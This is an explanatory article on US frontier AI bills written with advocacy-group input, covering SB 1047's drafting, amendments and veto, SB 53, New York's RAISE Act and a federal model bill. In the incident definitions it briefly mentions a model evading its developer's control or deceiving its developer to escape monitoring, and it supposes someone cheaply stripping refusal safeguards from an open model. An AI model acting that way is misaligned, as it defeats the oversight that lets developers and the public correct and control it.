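# Frontier AI bills drafted by advocacy groups and their reuse across US states and Congress

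## What model bills are and what a frontier AI bill contains

A model bill is draft legislation that people outside a legislature write for lawmakers to introduce, in whole or in part. Since 2023, AI safety advocacy groups in the United States have written or co-written such drafts to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known became California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Three states have since enacted laws on the same subject: California with SB 53 in 2025, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature then rewrote, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026. The bills regulate "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations.

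Anyone can write a model bill, including a single expert with a website. Industry groups, corporations, think tanks, public interest law firms and advocates usually write them, according to the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory*. The Center for Technological Responsibility's *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), a Brown University list of AI bills, includes three model bills from 2023 and 2024. There is one each from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organisation; Workday, a software company; and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings mostly Republican state legislators together with companies.

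ALEC is the best-studied producer of model bills. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) describes its process. Legislators and company representatives draft a text in joint task forces, the board approves it, and ALEC circulates it with talking points, research help and expert witnesses. A legislator then only has to introduce it in their own state. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a state legislator he would take ideas back from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own.

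Model bills appeal to lawmakers mostly because they save time. Lawmakers told the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that outside groups can study a proposal's effects in a way that legislators cannot. Some legislatures have few staff. *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), gives an average of 1,250 staff for full-time legislatures and 160 for the most part-time ones. Using data from 1995, Hertel-Fernandez found that ALEC's bills were more likely to become law where legislators had fewer resources and spent less time on legislation.

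A shortage of staff explains less about the use of model bills for frontier AI. NCSL puts California, New York and Michigan in its best-resourced group, with Illinois and Massachusetts just below, and these are the states where frontier AI bills have advanced furthest or drawn the most attention. A likelier reason in these states is a lack of expertise, since a legislature can employ a thousand people and still have almost nobody who knows how a developer trains and tests a large model.

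### From draft to law in California and New York

California formally recognizes outside drafters of bills. The legislator whose name is on a bill, called the "sponsor" in Congress, is called the "author" in California. The California State Assembly's *Glossary* defines a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group who developed the legislation and advocates its passage. The author's staff still do much of the work, such as preparing committee papers and dealing with opponents. The lobbyist Micheli (2024) notes in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* that even when a sponsor supplies the text, the legislature's own lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel draft the formal bill.

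Committee analyses usually name a bill's sponsors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The floor analysis of the later bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists Economic Security California Action again, along with Encode and the Secure AI Project, under the heading "source".

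This kind of sponsorship is common. Kroeger (2022) found in *Groups as Lawmakers* that 40 percent of the bills introduced in California between 1993 and 2014 had outside sponsors, as did more than 60 percent of those that became law. The true shares are probably higher, because the sponsor label is voluntary and everyone the broadcaster KQED interviewed thought it undercounted the practice.

Once introduced, a bill goes through committees, which can change it by roll-call vote, sometimes against the author's wishes. Even large changes may not last. An Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require yearly third-party audits starting in 2030, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 53*. The text that reached the governor did not include the audits. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate.

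New York's governor can also use a chapter amendment, a second bill that the legislature agrees to pass in exchange for the governor's signature on the first. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, gives a hypothetical example. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000, and the governor signs on condition that a follow-up bill sets it at $12,000. The $2,000 limit is the law until the governor signs the follow-up bill, usually a few months later.

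The governor, the leaders of both houses and the bill's legislative sponsors negotiate these deals in private. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, the deals are only handshake agreements. A chapter amendment may correct a wrong cross-reference or remove the bill's main provisions, and the public sees the exact wording only when legislators introduce the amendment. A group that has spent a year on a draft therefore faces a second negotiation after the legislature passes the bill.

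Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed the agreed changes on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The follow-up bill repealed the original article of law and replaced it with a new one.

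### The parts of a frontier AI bill

Frontier AI bills tend to have the same components. New York's chapter amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), contains most of them and is a convenient example.

The bill first defines who it covers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. Universities and small companies are mostly not covered. SB 1047 also covered operators of large computing clusters.

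Next comes the severe harm that the bill aims to prevent, on which many of the later duties depend. New York's term is "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
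- it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already public in a similar form does not count. The list is closed, whereas the March 2024 version of SB 1047 ended its list with "other comparably severe threats", which left more for developers and courts to argue about.

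The central duty is to write a safety document, which recent bills call a frontier AI framework and earlier ones a safety and security protocol. A large developer must describe how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, reviews those measures before release, secures the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone would need to copy the model) and manages risk from models it uses only internally. The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds for acceptable risk, and it must then comply with the document it wrote. A developer could therefore satisfy much of the law by following a weak framework. SB 1047 would have gone further by barring a developer from training a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

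The publication requirements are meant to put some pressure on developers. Large developers must post the framework on their websites, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within thirty days. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

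Some frontier AI bills require developers to report safety incidents. New York's "critical safety incidents" include theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California, Illinois and a pending Massachusetts bill generally allow 15 days, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of six state bills with European and industry rules by the think tank CSIS.

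The bills differ most on third-party audits, in which an outside body checks the developer's compliance. New York and California ask developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators. According to CSIS, Illinois requires outside review, and a bill pending in Michigan would too.

Whistleblower rules, which bar companies from punishing workers who report dangers or violations, are more common. SB 1047 and SB 53 both include them. New York's legislators dropped them from the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

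Finally, a frontier AI bill sets penalties and names an enforcer. In California the Attorney General enforces the law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A late amendment cut the maximum civil penalty there from $10 million to $1 million, a California Legislature analysis shows. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 (2026). The state Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services share enforcement, according to the law firm Davis Polk. These sums are small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 instead tied the fine to the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, with a maximum of 10 percent for a first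 violation and 30 percent for repeat violations. If that cost was $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

### The compute threshold

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, but CSIS observes that most state bills still use its threshold as their reference point.

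An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in its training text. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction, and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. For a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (10^12) and 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13), the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

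Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is now covered. California counts later training toward the total, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, and New York's text has the same rule.

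The threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed, although CSIS defines FLOPs as operations per second. SB 1047 used both measures. Its rules for computing clusters applied to machines capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that theoretical speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer.

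Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the 10^26 threshold as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are better read as minimums because leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

Training computation is an appealing measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. Newsom made this objection in his veto of SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so. California's legislators later partly accepted this objection in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need further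 legislation.

Drafters have tried several ways to address the limits of compute thresholds. An early version of SB 1047 also covered models that performed similarly to those above the threshold. The European Union imposes its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but lets its AI Office designate smaller models case by case. New York's new office must report every year from 2028 and recommend any changes to the act.

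### Copied wording, copied structure and copied ideas

When one bill resembles another, the resemblance can lie in the wording, the structure or the ideas, and each calls for different evidence.

Copied wording, or text reuse, is the easiest to show. The findings in SB 53 state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The findings in New York's chapter amendment repeat the sentence, changing only the "but" before that phrase to "and". Two drafters would not arrive at the same sentence independently. The act's history also supports this inference. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the compromise between Hochul and the act's Assembly sponsor replaced much of the text with California's.

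Even so, bills can share wording because they drew on the same source. SB 1047 and the New York amendment both describe AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". That language closely follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, which any drafter could have used. Similarly, most opioid bills contain the same standard definition of an opioid, according to the National Press Foundation.

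A bill copies another's structure when it has the same components in much the same arrangement but uses its own language or numbers. Michigan's bill has the usual safety document, risk assessment and whistleblower protection, but it covers developers based on their spending on computation (more than $5 million on one model and $100 million over twelve months) and lets them choose whether and how to report incidents.

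Copied ideas spread the furthest and are the hardest to trace. Biden's order sorted models by training compute, and state bills adopted the approach with a threshold of 10^26 operations. European negotiators used that threshold as a benchmark but settled on a lower one. Laws can share an idea without one having been drafted from another. CSIS attributes much of the convergence to the same handful of companies, many of the same civil society groups and some of the same academics taking part in both the American and European processes between 2023 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and soon after its veto was chairing a working group on the European Union's code of practice.

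## SB 1047: an advocacy group's draft is introduced, amended and vetoed, 2023–2024

SB 1047 began as an outline in SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in September 2023. SB 294 was an intent bill, which announces a plan for legislation but has no operative text. Lawmakers use such bills to collect comments before they write the full version, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023).

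The outline already had most of the later bill's provisions. Developers of the largest models would disclose which dangers they tested for and how they would respond to warning signs, and a reviewing body would assess the disclosures and carry out audits. Developers would be liable for damage from foreseeable risks. Cloud companies would have to identify their largest customers, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. The harder drafting, such as defining a frontier model, came later. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that SB 294 did not define the term.

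By then, Wiener had consulted people in industry and academia. One of the groups he consulted, according to the press release, was the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano wanted the state to require developers to have clear policies for detecting dangerous capabilities, and this idea became the centre of SB 1047.

### Who wrote which parts

Three advocacy groups helped turn the outline into a bill and co-sponsored it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit led by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks; Encode Justice, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted to reduce a few large companies' control over the AI industry.

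Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said in May 2024 on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, that Wiener had asked the sponsors to help flesh out the intent bill. They gave technical advice, he said, and Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. In August Calvin told another podcast, 80,000 Hours, that the groups had put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions, and that Wiener was deeply involved in the details.

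Brandon Gorrell (2024) described the arrangement more critically, writing on the website Pirate Wires that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". His article relies on Calvin's podcast interview and Hendrycks's detailed public defence of the bill, and cites no draft or correspondence. The two accounts are largely compatible, since an outside group can write most of a bill while the senator decides what stays in it.

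The accounts differ more on the order of events. Calvin said in May that the Center for AI Safety had set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help. He later told Pirate Wires that the center set up the fund after Wiener had approached it about co-sponsoring a bill. By the second account, the center already had this bill in mind when it created the bill's main sponsor.

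The origin of CalCompute is also unclear. The blog Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the idea to Economic Security and reports that someone made a deal to combine that group's wishes with the safety groups' wishes. Yet CalCompute was already in SB 294, and Wiener's office traced it to a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either Economic Security was advising Wiener before September 2023, earlier than Calvin's account implies, or the blog's sources gave the group too much credit.

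Few passages of the bill have a documented author. One that does is the definition of artificial intelligence, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee worked out with Wiener and others by combining international and federal wording. The amendments show that legislative committees and a company the bill would have regulated shaped other passages. It is fair to say that the technical text started as an advocacy group's draft, but that is a poor description of the bill that reached the governor.

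### The bill in early 2024

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no existing model exceeded the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, and training one that did would cost more than $100 million. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version describes the bill's early mechanisms.

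The bill regulated "covered models", which included models above the threshold and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, models would need less computation to meet that fixed standard, so the bill would have covered smaller models over time. The committee complained that it was unclear who would choose the benchmarks for the comparison.

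The main duty was to attempt a "positive safety determination". Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a mass-casualty weapon or cause $500 million of damage in a cyberattack. The developer had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes others might make to the model after training. If it could rule out such a capability, it certified this to the state under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties.

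A developer that could not rule out the danger could still train the model, but it had to protect the model from theft, follow guidance from government and industry, write a safety and security protocol, and test the model after training. If the tests showed no hazardous capability, the developer could make the determination. Otherwise it had to add safeguards before release and certify its compliance every year. The bill prohibited training or release only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

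A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that it is not allowed to train. The committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which required developers only to determine whether they could vouch for the model. It expected that most could not do so before training. The committee was right about the requirement, but the early determination then had little purpose, since nearly every developer would have to follow the longer procedure anyway.

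Developers without a positive determination also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", a capability opponents called a kill switch. The committee described a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer and storage device.

A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would have received the certifications, issued safety guidance, accredited outside auditors, published anonymised incident reports and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also have proposed jury instructions for lawsuits by people a model had injured.

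Companies that operated large computing clusters had to record the identity, means of payment, internet addresses and business purpose of any customer who bought enough computation to train a covered model. They also had to keep the records for seven years and be able to cut off the computation in an emergency. These companies and the developers of covered models had to publish uniform prices and could not discriminate between customers. The pricing rule had little to do with catastrophic risk, and Economic Security defended it as a way to help startups compete with companies tied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

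The Attorney General could sue for penalties linked to the cost of developing the model. If harm had occurred or a threat to public safety was imminent, a court could also award damages to victims and order the model shut down or its weights deleted. Affiliated companies could share the liability if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to escape it.

CalCompute, a proposed computing cluster, was the bill's only offer of help to the industry. To show the need for it, the committee quoted a *Washington Post* comparison: Meta was planning to acquire 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. The bill required the Department of Technology to commission a plan for the cluster but did not create it. It also allowed the department to accept private donations, a provision that worried the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that otherwise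 supported the bill.

### How the bill changed

The Senate had amended the bill three times by mid-April, according to the heading of Wiener, Roth and Stern's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The larger changes came later, in the Assembly. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made some in June, and Wiener accepted a long list of amendments on August 15, before the bill reached the Assembly floor. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by the sponsors, is a guide to the August changes.

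| When | Earlier text | Replacement | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June | Models above 10^26 operations, or with similar performance | Models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train | Critics worried about startups |
| By June | Shutdown of every copy and derivative | Shutdown of those under the developer's control | Answered fears among open-source developers |
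| June | Exemption from most duties for models judged safe in advance | Same duties for every covered model | Assembly privacy committee |
| June | Outside audits "as appropriate" | Compulsory outside audits from 2028 | Future of Life Institute; Assembly privacy committee |
| August | Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board | Anthropic; also saved money |
| August | Civil penalties without any harm | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent danger | Anthropic, in a stricter form |
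| August | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance to the Attorney General | Anthropic and startups |
| August | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety protocol | Anthropic asked for the second part |
| August | Safety protocols sent to the Division | Redacted protocols published online | Anthropic |
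| August | Uniform public prices | Nothing | Anthropic, startups and larger companies |
| August | Adjustable threshold for fine-tuned models | Permanent threshold of $10 million | Anthropic; also meant to protect open models |
| August | CalCompute under the Department of Technology | CalCompute in the University of California | Assembly privacy committee |

Because of the $100 million condition, the amended bill would have exempted more powerful models as computation became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and the bill would no longer cover it. A developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost condition. The early bill would instead have covered more models as technology improved. The state could have adjusted the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed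 the $100 million.

The new standard, "reasonable care", required a developer to behave as a reasonable person would in its position, which is the usual test for negligence. The earlier standard, "reasonable assurance", had required a safety protocol to give grounds for confidence that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Calvin argued that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary law and that many in the industry wrongly believed software companies could not be sued. He pointed out that an open-source licence may protect a developer from claims by the person who accepted it, but cannot waive the rights of anyone else who is injured. The August text also limited responsibility to harm that the developer had caused or "materially enabled", so a developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the developer's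 help.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the best-documented influence on the August text. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made the changes it listed. It wanted to reduce the bill to a "safety core". Developers would have to write and publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what the protocol contained. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it.

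The company's executives had spent months writing its safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company therefore thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would do worse, whereas liability would leave the choice of precautions to the people who knew most. A company cannot pay for damage far beyond its own value, however, so the threat of a lawsuit deters least where the possible harm is greatest. The bill's sponsors kept some ways to act before any harm occurred. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a violation, and the August amendments made the rules for auditors binding.

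On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new text was about halfway between the original bill and the version Anthropic had proposed. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, which is a generous reading. Anthropic had wanted Wiener to remove the duties on cloud companies and narrow the whistleblower protections, but he did neither. Developers still had 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the 15 days that Anthropic had requested and SB 53 later allowed.

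In its August letter, Anthropic also blamed the sponsors for part of the opposition, saying they had realized only very late how much burdensome or unrelated rules could hurt the bill's chances. The pricing rule supports that criticism. It served the aims of one coalition member, drew objections from startups as well as large companies, and was later removed without weakening the safety provisions.

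### Objections and replies

Trade groups for the largest technology companies opposed the bill from February, but startups and their investors became vocal only around early summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. In an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a partner at the firm said founders and investors felt "blindsided". By July, Wiener was comparing the dispute to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and he told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

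The most difficult objection concerned open models. Their developers could not have complied with the original shutdown clause, because once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy or modify it and nobody can recall it. Some critics kept attacking the clause after Wiener had narrowed it. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in August that the bill's penalties and restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation across the country, according to a summary on Publicnow. Calvin replied that Li was simply wrong about the shutdown rules, which by then exempted copies outside the developer's control.

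A stronger version of the objection survived the amendments. Developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent harm by people who modified their models, which is harder for a company that gives the weights away. Calvin accepted that opponents could hold this view in good faith. He imagined a future version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, that could easily find ways to attack critical infrastructure. Meta trains the model to refuse such requests, but someone cheaply removes the safeguard. Calvin thought Meta should bear some responsibility because it could have foreseen this. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups, argued instead that responsibility belongs to the people who misuse a model. It made this argument in a letter that about 140 startups signed, as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* describes. The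 amendments could not resolve this disagreement about who should carry the risk of open release.

The same letter warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Until August, the bill did expose developers to perjury charges, but perjury means lying on purpose, and the bill did not apply to companies training models for less than $100 million. Wiener had answered similar claims in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). In August, a16z (2024) replied that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in technology. Calvin estimated, based on conversations with people familiar with such work, that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or less than $10 million for a $100 million model. No developer had yet complied with a law of this kind.

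Opponents also criticised the use of training computation as a measure of danger. The Chamber of Commerce coalition predicted in April that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. It argued that the bill equated size with risk, and so missed small, dangerous models while burdening large, responsible ones. Calvin compared the threshold to a speed limit, which ignores traffic and weather but gives drivers a clear rule. He conceded that the bill would miss some dangerous models, but doubted that a California liability law would stop such a model from spreading if anyone could train it for $10,000. This is a good defence of a clear threshold, though it also implies that the bill could have offered protection only while dangerous capabilities remained expensive.

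Some critics objected to any state law on the subject. *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, made this case within weeks of the bill's introduction. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, preferred to leave AI to the agencies that already regulate each field. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the country has no department of electricity or of computers, and predicted that established industries would use a central AI regulator to keep out competition. Members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, joined the opposition in August. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, also wrote in a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats that she supported some provisions.

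When OpenAI opposed the bill, Wiener replied that its letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). The sponsors told those who wanted Congress to act that California had passed its own laws on data privacy and green energy while Congress stalled. Calvin suspected that many opponents cared less about the bill's text than about other states copying a California law, and that they wanted to stop regulation of models before it began.

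### The dispute over Gray Swan

Gray Swan, a company Hendrycks had co-founded to sell AI security tools, launched publicly in July. The bill he was promoting would require companies to test and audit their models, and Gorrell argued that he could profit from a market he had helped to create. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the required audits, which would resemble an accountant's check that a company had done what it promised. Gorrell answered that developers might still buy Gray Swan's tools to produce the evidence for those audits.

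On July 25, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. It also said it had no position on SB 1047 and would not become a compliance auditor. Fortune (2024) later gave the same account. Astral Codex Ten values the equity at about $20 million and treats the decision as proof of integrity.

Hendrycks had a financial interest while campaigning for the bill and gave it up only after critics drew attention to it. But the history of the audit rule weakens the accusation that he wrote the bill to enrich himself. The March version let developers decide when an outside audit was appropriate. The Future of Life Institute asked for compulsory audits in April, and an Assembly committee added them in June. The testing duties, however, were in the bill from the start, and they might also have created customers for Gray Swan.

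Opponents had interests too. Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by a16z, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the venture capital firms had invested in the industry the bill would regulate. These interests gave each side a reason to discuss the other's motives during the weeks when legislators were deciding on the text, but they don't settle whether the provisions were sound.

### The votes and the veto

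The Senate first passed the bill in May, 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Wiener's office announced the results as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate, but the final recorded votes were 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the bill had become weaker. The Assembly total was six votes short of the number needed to override a veto.

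Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to its scope. He warned about smaller, specialised models and wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict rules to a large model even when it performed a basic task, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

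Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote in his veto message that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He did not say that the risks were imaginary or that California should leave the matter to Congress, and he did not mention the drafters, the audits or the effect on open models. On the same day he announced a group of experts to advise on what should come next.

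Supporters doubted that these were the real reasons. Astral Codex Ten claims that nobody sincerely wanted a bill that regulated small models more, and suggests that Newsom was repaying wealthy technology investors, including Ron Conway, who had helped him defeat a 2021 recall campaign and lobbied against the bill. Conway's lobbying may have mattered, but the blog offers no direct evidence that it decided the outcome. The blog's first claim is also too strong, because the Chamber of Commerce coalition had complained in April that the bill failed to deal with small, malicious models. However, the coalition was not asking for a stricter law, and Newsom did not propose one.

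### What remained usable

Before SB 1047 reached Newsom, Wiener had removed the new regulatory division, the threat of perjury, the safety determination before training and the pricing rule, and had sharply limited penalties where no harm had occurred. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it still complained of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". Newsom objected mainly to the compute threshold, but nobody had offered an alternative that a developer could apply before training a model, and later drafters kept it.

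Liability and compulsory audits remained in dispute. Anthropic wanted the law to centre on liability, Y Combinator opposed liability for unintended misuse, and Newsom did not address the issue. Anthropic warned in its August letter that without a stronger incentive, companies could publish very weak safety plans and risk only public disapproval.

Few people had objected to making developers publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it. The largest companies had already promised to do something similar, and Anthropic saw "very little downside" in making it law. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute in the letter that opposed the rest of the bill. Anthropic agreed that whistleblower protections make sense but objected to the breadth of those in the bill. After the veto, Ball, who had argued against the bill all year, suggested that its supporters break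 it into smaller pieces and try again with audits, whistleblower protections or transparency.

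## Model bills published without a legislative sponsor, 2024–2025

Some drafters published a bill before looking for someone to introduce it, whereas SB 1047 had a senator behind it before its sponsors wrote the text. The most ambitious of these unsponsored bills was the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). Four volunteers with no political experience started CAIP, a small advocacy group in Washington, in June 2023.

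The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) posted the text of its model bill on March 11, 2024, and announced it to the press on April 9. The first posting, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), linked the draft to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and invited congressional offices to use all or some of the draft. Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's executive director and a former product safety litigator, was responsible for writing and editing the bill. He explained in a later fundraising appeal that the group had chosen Congress because a new president can cancel an executive order and Congress can override a state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws.

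### How the 2024 act would have worked

The act would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. In *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving.

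The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- **Low concern** at first meant systems trained with less than 10^24 operations. Their developers had no duties.
- **Medium concern** meant systems at or above 10^24 operations that did not belong in a higher tier. Developers had to register their training plans in advance and test the system every month. If it scored 80 percent on any of several listed benchmarks, they had to stop training and report it.
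- **High concern** meant systems at or near the frontier, or with a capability that could pose a major security risk. These needed permits.
- **Extremely high concern** was a tier that the agency would define within a year. It would consider, among other things, whether anyone had proved mathematically that the system was safe. Mowshowitz expected no system in this tier to pass, which would have made it a ban until better safety methods existed.

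The 10^24 threshold was a hundredth of SB 1047's. By the rule of thumb for language models, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches it when trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens of text. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^24 would cost about $1 million, so the registration and testing duties would have covered many more developers than SB 1047. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the model bill's aims, thought the threshold was too low.

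A high-concern system needed up to four permits, covering the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights and deployment. A training permit covered one system with the features its developer had declared, and a deployment permit covered one version for one set of users. A substantial change required a new application. Developers of specialised systems, such as those for fraud detection or weather forecasting, could use a form of less than two pages.

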